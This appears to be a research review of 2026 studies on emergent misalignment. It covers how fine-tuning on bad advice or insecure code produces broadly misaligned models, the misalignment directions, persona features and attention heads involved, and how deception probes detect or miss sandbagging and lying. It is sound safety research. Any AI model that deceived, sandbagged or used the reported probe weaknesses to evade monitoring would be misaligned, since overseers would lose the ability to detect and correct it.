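Fine-tunes of one model can share important attention heads as well as a direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each version into the original model, and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads in all three would be about 0.001.

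Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output those heads would have had in the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This test used only nine prompts, but the top heads beat all ten random sets in every version. The output of the three shared heads was also partly interchangeable between versions. The obvious explanation for their position is that all three versions started with the same heads doing the same jobs.

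But the direction depends on the training data even within one base model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from several fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B. The medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, much as Soligo and colleagues would predict, but the medical and insecure-code directions were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. A company that removed the wrong fine-tune's direction as a safeguard could therefore make its model much more misaligned.

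This may be compatible with the OpenAI result, even though the toxic persona feature was active in all of the misaligned versions of GPT-4o, including those trained on insecure code. An average difference between two sets of answers mixes everything that differs between them, including their format. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents a malicious character, the second represents features of advice, and the third represents features of code. The vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) both contain the malicious character, but their cosine similarity is only 0.04. Researchers could test this explanation by using an SAE to look for persona features in the Olmo fine-tunes.

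The behaviour isn't uniform either. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If a behaviour's rate is $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance from 20% to 100%. Pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. Two models with the same misalignment score may therefore need different monitors.

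### Counting the independent cases

The OpenAI evidence covers many fine-tuned models but only one weight origin, GPT-4o. Haseeb and Tahir's evidence also has only one origin. Soligo and colleagues stayed within the Qwen2.5 family, and their similarity scores are meaningful only for models that share a coordinate system, which in practice means a shared base model. If one misaligned model had also learned from another's outputs, it could have acquired the same direction through subliminal learning.

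*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of convergence. It repeats the OpenAI procedure in four open models from three families, with a separate SAE for each model. Similar kinds of feature became more active in all four models, including features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

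However, the features with the strongest effect when steered differed. The table shows the highest rates of misaligned answers from steering the original task's well-behaved fine-tunes and, for comparison, from fine-tuning on harmful data.

| Model | Strongest feature | Steering | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
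| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of them, and prioritized the kinds that earlier studies had reported. The shared categories could therefore partly reflect what they were looking for. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from those that had changed most. Steering with the random features made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones. So the kind of feature matters, although only about a fifth of the chosen features worked.

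Together with GPT-4o, this makes five models from four developers. If we treat all five as independent successes, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that another such model has features of this kind extends down to 0.55. The number of independent cases is lower than five because all the models learned from large amounts of web text, and Google made two of them. The four open models also shared fine-tuning data written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

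### Whether training forces the result

A model that predicts human text has to continue the speech of villains, swindlers and satirists, so it probably needs some representation of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea by extracting a persona subspace from a model before any misaligned version of it exists. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated their features. Many of these documents described fictional villains or people who dominate others.

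They then had a language model write questions and answers based on the documents for Gemma 3's strongest feature, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 on them. After this, 8.3% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned, compared with 3.8% when the questions and answers came from random documents. The two models seem to associate similar content with misbehaviour, although they may have learned this from similar data. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment.

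Even if every language model represents villains, fine-tuning doesn't have to use those representations. A model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved checkpoints while training 12 open models on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. A model can therefore learn nearly all of the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned.

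Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is compatible with the early-stopping result if the broad change helps mainly with the final reduction in training loss. The constraint would then depend on how long developers train, which they can control.

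### What the existing reruns show

Emergent misalignment itself does not recur reliably. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and another 3 did with one. The two consistent cases were the only chat models above 200 billion parameters. However, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, and Vetter and colleagues made all four of their models misaligned by training them on bad advice, though the largest has only 27 billion parameters. The type of training data probably explains much of the difference, since Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice.

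Some experiments changed one factor at a time. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version, so safety training is not necessary for the effect. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, and found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment rate.

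Minor properties of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. Researchers rerunning the procedure should therefore match the length and format of the examples before comparing directions.

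The most direct test of the persona explanation would be to train base models with and without text about malicious characters, then fine-tune both on bad advice. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do this.

### Syed's test across four families

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) tested whether a misalignment direction can be transferred from one model family to another. Syed fine-tuned four small models on the same insecure code. For each model, the direction was the average last-layer activation over 115 prompts after fine-tuning minus the average before. Syed then fitted a ridge map between each pair of models and used it to transfer the directions.

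Syed counted how many of 115 replies contained code or referred to insecure programming. Before steering, the fine-tuned models gave between 49 and 83 such replies. The table shows how many fewer they gave when Syed subtracted each direction.

| Target model | Own direction | From Qwen | From Gemma | From Llama | From Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38 | – | 43 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51 | 46 | 23 | – | 13 |
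| Ministral-3-3B | 38 | 25 | 20 | 0 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Six of the 12 carried directions had a substantial effect, and one did better than the target's own direction. These effects are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because in all six cases a random direction of the same length achieved at least half of the reduction. In five of the six, so did a direction at right angles to the carried one. The models' own directions passed the same tests in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while Gemma's result depended on which random direction Syed used.

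So the reductions in code are not evidence that the four families share a misalignment direction. They don't show that the families' directions differ either, because the test had several weaknesses.

One possible explanation for the effective transfers is the length of the vectors. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions as long as the model's own direction removed at most two code replies. All six effective transfers were into these three models, but in those transfers the random controls also had large effects. The transferred vectors were probably much longer, and adding a long enough vector in any direction may disrupt what fine-tuning added. Syed also interprets the reductions as general disruption. Repeating the experiment with shorter vectors would show whether the transferred direction has any effect of its own.

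The maps may also have been too inaccurate to transfer the direction. Syed fitted them on only 115 prompts, while each activation vector has more than 1,000 coordinates. Armstrong and colleagues found that transferred refusal directions easily beat such controls when the map covers the relevant prompts, so linear maps can work between families.

It is also unclear how much Syed's direction has to do with misalignment. It separates a model before fine-tuning from the same model afterwards, whereas Soligo and colleagues separated harmful answers from harmless ones. A model would count as misaligned on Syed's measure if it added harmless code to a recipe, but not if it recommended poison in plain English. Syed did train one Qwen model on secure code as a control and found an effect size of zero. That result is surprising and worth checking, since almost any fine-tuning should move the activations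 a little.

Persona features that researchers find separately in each model are unaffected by these results, because they don't depend on a map.

### What to expect in a new model

Another fine-tune of the same base model is the easiest case. The persona features are probably still there, and monitoring them is a reasonable starting point. A direction from one fine-tune should also work on another if both were trained on similar advice. If the training data has a different format, the company should build a new direction, given what happened when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model.

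It is reasonable to expect a new transformer family to have features for malicious or manipulative characters, and some of these can be expected to cause misalignment when steered. There is much less reason to expect the strongest feature to be the same as in another family. A company should train or obtain an SAE for the new model and repeat the search, with random features as a control. Nobody has yet shown that a misalignment direction taken from another family works better than a random one, so such a direction should not serve as a safeguard.

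The evidence is mixed for models that are not pure transformers. Li and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B, a hybrid that has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, according to its developer, Qwen. A misalignment direction built in that model predicted fairly well how adding random tokens to a prompt would change the harmfulness of the answers (correlation 0.69), but it predicted the effect of paraphrasing the prompt poorly (0.15). These correlations don't show that the direction controls the behaviour.

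Another hybrid, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, with an average shift of 0.001 in the tests by Domingues and colleagues, compared with 0.565 for the most susceptible model. They suggest that the fine-tuning method may be responsible, because in 48 layers it didn't change the parts that combine information across tokens. Hybrid designs don't prevent misalignment in general, since Qwen3.5-27B is also a hybrid and became misaligned. Newer safety training could also explain the resistance, since Qwen3.8-27B and the second most resistant model, Gemma 4, were the two newest models. Fine-tuning the recurrent layers of Qwen3.8-27B as well would help to separate these explanations.

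None of these experiments included a model without attention, such as Mamba, so the finding is untested there. Persona features seem more likely to recur in Mamba than any particular attention head, because they probably come from the training text. Researchers transferring a direction to Mamba should probably avoid the last layer, which Syed used. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), three-quarters of the way through the layers, Mamba matched transformers on which inputs are most similar almost as closely as transformers matched one another. At the last layer, its match was clearly lower, at 0.23 against 0.39 on one set of inputs.

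### Deception probes

Deception probes raise a different problem, because a team can follow the same recipe in a new model and still get a poor probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known example in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested several kinds of probe on two forms of deception that were not in the training data, concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety test). A logistic regression probe performed best.

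*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on a model that receives an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive, followed by the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". This opening is the same in both cases and ends before the statement becomes true or false. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received, so it should detect an intention to deceive rather than a false sentence. In the original model, its AUC was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging.

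Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe in Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets of that model's own honest and deceptive answers. They also built probes with 23 other pairs of instructions, most of which targeted a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The table shows the AUC on some of the datasets.

| Test | Original instructions | Best of the 23 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
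| Persuasion game in which the model is told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The rebuilt probe was barely better than chance on sandbagging. It did worse than chance when the model lied about known facts under pressure, tending to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The right-hand column also overstates performance, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The single probe that did best on a separate validation set averaged only 0.721.

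We can't attribute all of the decline to the change of model, since most of the test datasets changed too. Sandbagging is the closest to a direct comparison, but a 9-billion-parameter model may sandbag differently from a 70-billion-parameter one. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run both models' probes on all ten datasets, using each model's own answers.

Gemma's activations may still contain the information despite the low scores. Probes trained on examples from each dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, although they may have relied on cues peculiar to that dataset. The difficulty is that "deception" covers several behaviours, which a single probe does not detect equally well. Earlier work that Natarajan and colleagues cite found that these probes also flag fiction and role-play, which aren't deception.

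The probe's sensitivity to its instructions did recur across the two models. When Natarajan and colleagues varied the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance in Gemma-2-9B and 71.0% in Llama-3.3-70B. A team that rebuilds a deception probe should therefore decide which kind of deception it most needs to catch, write instructions to match, and test the probe on examples of that kind from the new model.
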